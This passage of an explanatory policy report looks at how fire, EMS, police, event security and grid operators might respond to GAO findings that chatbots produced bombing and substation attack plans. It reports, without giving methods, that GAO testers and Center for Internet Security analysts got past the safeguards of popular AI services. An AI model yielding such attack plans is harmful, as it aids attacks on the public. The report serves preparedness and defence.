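Whatever Congress does, fire departments, ambulance services, police forces and power companies have to decide whether to prepare differently because of GAO's findings. GAO gave them no advice on this.

### Advice from the trade press

The fire and ambulance press covered the report on the day it came out. Bill Carey (2026) wrote *GAO: AI-generated attack plans raise preparedness questions for first responders* for the firefighters' site FireRescue1, and its sister site EMS1 ran the story for ambulance crews. Both sites filed it under mass gatherings, mass-casualty incidents and incident command, the system for deciding who is in charge at an emergency. FireRescue1's page title adds "What fire and EMS should train on".

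These training topics come from the trade press, since GAO tested chatbots, not emergency services. They are sensible choices because two of the four plans were for bombs meant to cause mass casualties. After such an attack, crews would need to set up a command post quickly and sort many injured people, whether or not a chatbot helped the bomber. The grid plans are less relevant to fire crews, although a long blackout would bring them more calls, for example from people who rely on medical equipment at home.

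EMS1 also filed the story under cybersecurity, which GAO's scenarios did not cover but which responders have separate reasons to worry about. Firehouse's *Building Resilience to AI’s Disruptions to Emergency Response* describes a January 2025 exercise on how AI could disrupt 911 services through cyberattacks, misinformation and fake calls that are almost impossible to tell from real ones. It recommends that fire, police, ambulance and 911 agencies prepare for this together. An ordinary bombing drill wouldn't prepare anyone for these threats, which would change the response itself. A fire chief who can add only one AI topic to the training calendar might do better to choose fake calls.

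### Whether there is less time to notice a plot

The main inference from GAO's findings is that AI may make plots harder to detect before an attack. If AI cuts planning from weeks to hours, relatives, neighbors and shop staff have less time to notice that something is wrong. A plotter may also ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a person, who might have called the police. The attack itself may look just like the ones responders already train for.

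Evidence supports only parts of this. The time saved is only GAO's estimate, and no published study appears to show that police get fewer tips about plotters who use AI. The claim about the attack itself is the best supported, because emergency services are familiar with vehicle bombs and shootings.

An invented example shows how the number of contacts could matter. Suppose that a plotter normally has ten contacts with other people before an attack, such as asking for advice or buying supplies, and that each has an independent 5% chance of leading to a tip. The chance of at least one tip is

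1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

If a chatbot replaces four of those contacts, the chance falls to about 26%. But the chatbot company can also call the police. If there is a 19% chance that it notices the plotter and calls in time, the overall chance rises back to about 40%. Police therefore have a direct interest in the companies' reporting rules, such as the one OpenAI relaxed in connection with the Tumbler Ridge case.

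Many warning signs also have little to do with planning. A 2018 FBI study of 63 active shooters in the United States found that they had shown, on average, four or five worrying behaviors that other people could see. The most common were signs of poor mental health, trouble getting along with others and talk of violence. Using a chatbot doesn't hide the first two, but it might hide the third if someone confides in it instead of a friend. Bombers may behave differently from shooters, but the study gives reason to doubt that faster planning would keep most plotters from being noticed.

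### Federal bulletins on AI

The federal government has warned first responders about extremists' use of AI since at least 2024. The warnings come from the Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team (JCAT), in which the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Counterterrorism Center work with state and local officials. JCAT's *Violent Extremists’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions that extremists might use "instructional chatbots" to plan or train for operations, but much of its advice is about recognizing fake images, voices and videos. That made sense in May 2024, when extremists mainly used AI to produce and spread propaganda.

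JCAT's advice on evidence is more useful for investigating attack planning. It tells officers to document online evidence as carefully as evidence from a crime scene, and to report suspicious activity to the FBI or to a fusion center, a state or local office that shares intelligence. Police could easily apply this advice to a suspect's chatbot history. JCAT also warns that AI companies may train future systems on whatever officers type into their tools, so an investigator who pastes a suspect's plan into a public chatbot to check whether the plan would work could be giving the company sensitive material.

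Two later JCAT bulletins add little on this subject. *Emerging Technologies and Possible Malign Uses by Terrorists* (July 2024) warned that new technologies could help terrorists with planning and plotting, and advised responders to learn how. *Terrorist Use of AI to Facilitate Fraud Requires Adaptability* (June 2026) was published after GAO had run its tests, but it is about fraud.

By early December, none of the FBI, DHS or the grid's reliability body appeared to have issued a public bulletin on GAO's findings. Agencies also circulate restricted bulletins, so police chiefs and power companies may have heard more than the public. A public bulletin would still help people who may not receive the restricted ones, such as volunteer firefighters and hotel security managers.

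### Large public events

The most specific advice on events comes from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps state and local governments with security. *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026) describes how the center's analysts got past the safeguards of three popular AI services in the second half of 2025. They ran similar tests about stadiums and large events in February and March 2026, just before GAO's tests.

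The second study, *An Examination of AI-Enabled Threats to Event and Stadium Security* (2026), acknowledges that ordinary research would probably have found the same information. The analysts still urge police, public safety officials and infrastructure operators to update their threat assessments, monitoring and investigative techniques. They also judge, with moderate confidence, that developers are unlikely to make their models much safer while keeping them fully useful for legitimate purposes. The center charges for membership in its information-sharing service, so it has some incentive to make threats seem serious, but its results are consistent with GAO's.

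Updating a threat assessment needn't take much work. A planner who used to assume that a lone amateur would know little about an event could now assume that the amateur has a good summary of all the public information about it.

The main federal tool for event security is the DHS Special Event Assessment Rating. State and local officials submit their events, and DHS rates each on a five-level scale that helps determine how much federal support it gets. The Secret Service leads security planning for the few events the government designates as National Special Security Events. Both arrangements work regardless of how an attacker plans, but if planning can take less than a day, someone could choose an event after officials have finished assessing it. That makes a last review of intelligence shortly before the event more valuable.

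### Vehicle bombs near hotels and convention centers

DHS and the FBI have long published a reference card that shows how far people should stay from suspected bombs of different sizes, including those in vehicles. Hotels and convention centers can use it to plan evacuations. The distances depend on the size of the bomb, so they apply equally to one that someone planned with a chatbot.

The DHS Office for Bombing Prevention has also run a program that teaches businesses to recognize and report suspicious purchases of bomb-making materials. GAO's findings arguably make this program more important, because a plotter who can consult a chatbot instead of people who know about explosives still has to get the materials. Neither the card nor the program appears to have changed in the two and a half weeks after GAO released its report.

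GAO's hotel plan resembles a real case from January 2025, when a vehicle exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel. The driver, an Army soldier, died, and seven other people had minor injuries. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that law enforcement described the explosion as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

Police announced the ChatGPT connection about a week after the explosion. The crews who put out the fire and treated the injured did not know about it, and knowing probably would not have changed what they did. The case supports the view that AI changes little about the response, at least for a fairly small attack. It is weaker evidence about novices because the driver had years of military training.

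### Substations and the physical security standard

Power companies, unlike hotels, have a binding federal standard for physical security. In April 2013, someone shot at and damaged a transmission substation near San Jose, California. In response, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in 2014 ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, to write one on physical attacks. FERC approved the standard, CIP-014, that November.

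According to NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025), the standard starts with a risk assessment, in which the owner of a transmission network must identify which of its substations could cause instability or cascading failures across the wider grid if damaged. The owner then assesses the threats to those sites and writes a security plan, and outside reviewers check the work.

In December 2022, a second attack, with gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for days. In response, FERC told NERC to review whether CIP-014 was good enough. NERC reported in April 2023 that the standard focused on the right sites but that companies carried out the risk assessment inconsistently.

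RTO Insider's *CIP-014*, a collection of news on the standard, reports that FERC rejected a call for new physical security standards and that panelists at a FERC-NERC conference opposed mandatory minimum protections for critical facilities. NERC instead set out to improve the risk assessment.

That took three years. NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), the third draft of the new version, gives June 2023 as the project's start and February 2026 as the planned date for the board's approval. The board adopted the standard on June 17, 2026, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. About 80% of the vote among companies and other registered organizations was in favor. NERC asked FERC to approve the standard on July 28, nearly four months before GAO released its report, so the new version is not a response to GAO's findings.

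AI companies replace their models much faster than NERC can revise a standard, so a rule that described particular AI tools would probably be out of date before FERC approved it. It therefore makes sense for the standard to focus on the damage that power companies need to prevent. CIP-014 already requires owners to consider threat warnings from law enforcement and federal agencies when they assess their sites, so a good bulletin on AI-aided planning could influence security plans without a new rule.

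GAO's grid scenario was about economic harm, whereas the CIP-014 standard is meant to stop failures from spreading across the grid. The Moore County attack caused serious local hardship without threatening the wider network. Regulators could extend the standard to substations whose loss would mainly hurt a local economy, but electricity customers would pay for the extra protection. Spare equipment and faster repairs might be better value, because they also help after storms and accidents.

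Power companies may also need to consider what they publish. Researchers at the University of Nebraska at Omaha studied how people with different levels of skill could combine public data with generative AI to plan attacks on infrastructure. The Omaha World-Herald reports that infrastructure operators have traditionally worried more about insiders, classified information and sophisticated technology. Removing public data would make life harder for engineers, local planners and residents, and copies may survive elsewhere, so it is probably easier to be careful about new material than to withdraw what is already public.

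Defenders can use AI too. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that department officials say AI helps them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. The department can presumably combine AI with engineering data that an outside attacker doesn't have.

### The case for changing little

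Bombings and shootings are old methods that emergency services have long prepared for. A decade before GAO's report, FireRescue1's *Fire, EMS must plan, train to mitigate terror attacks* (2016) passed on best practices for ambulance crews and hospitals from a National Academy of Medicine paper. On this view, departments should start with such advice, and those that already follow it have little to add.

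Research on terrorism gives this view some support. HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats* summarizes a brief which argues that AI's biggest effect may be to make familiar activities, such as propaganda and recruitment, faster and cheaper. The brief also cautions against focusing only on highly sophisticated attacks. In a Hudson Institute article on the Islamic State, Broekaert and Clarke point out that a terrorist group can innovate without becoming more effective, but they also warn that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects.

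If those gains led to more attacks, responders would need the same kind of preparation but more of it. Suppose a city has a 1% chance of a major bombing each year, and regular drills would save ten lives if one happened. The drills then save an average of 0.1 lives a year. If AI doubled the chance of a bombing, they would save 0.2, and a city that had narrowly rejected them as too expensive might reasonably change its mind. GAO did not estimate how much AI raises the chance of an attack, so its report is a poor basis for a large increase in spending but a better one for inexpensive changes, such as teaching detectives to ask for chatbot records.
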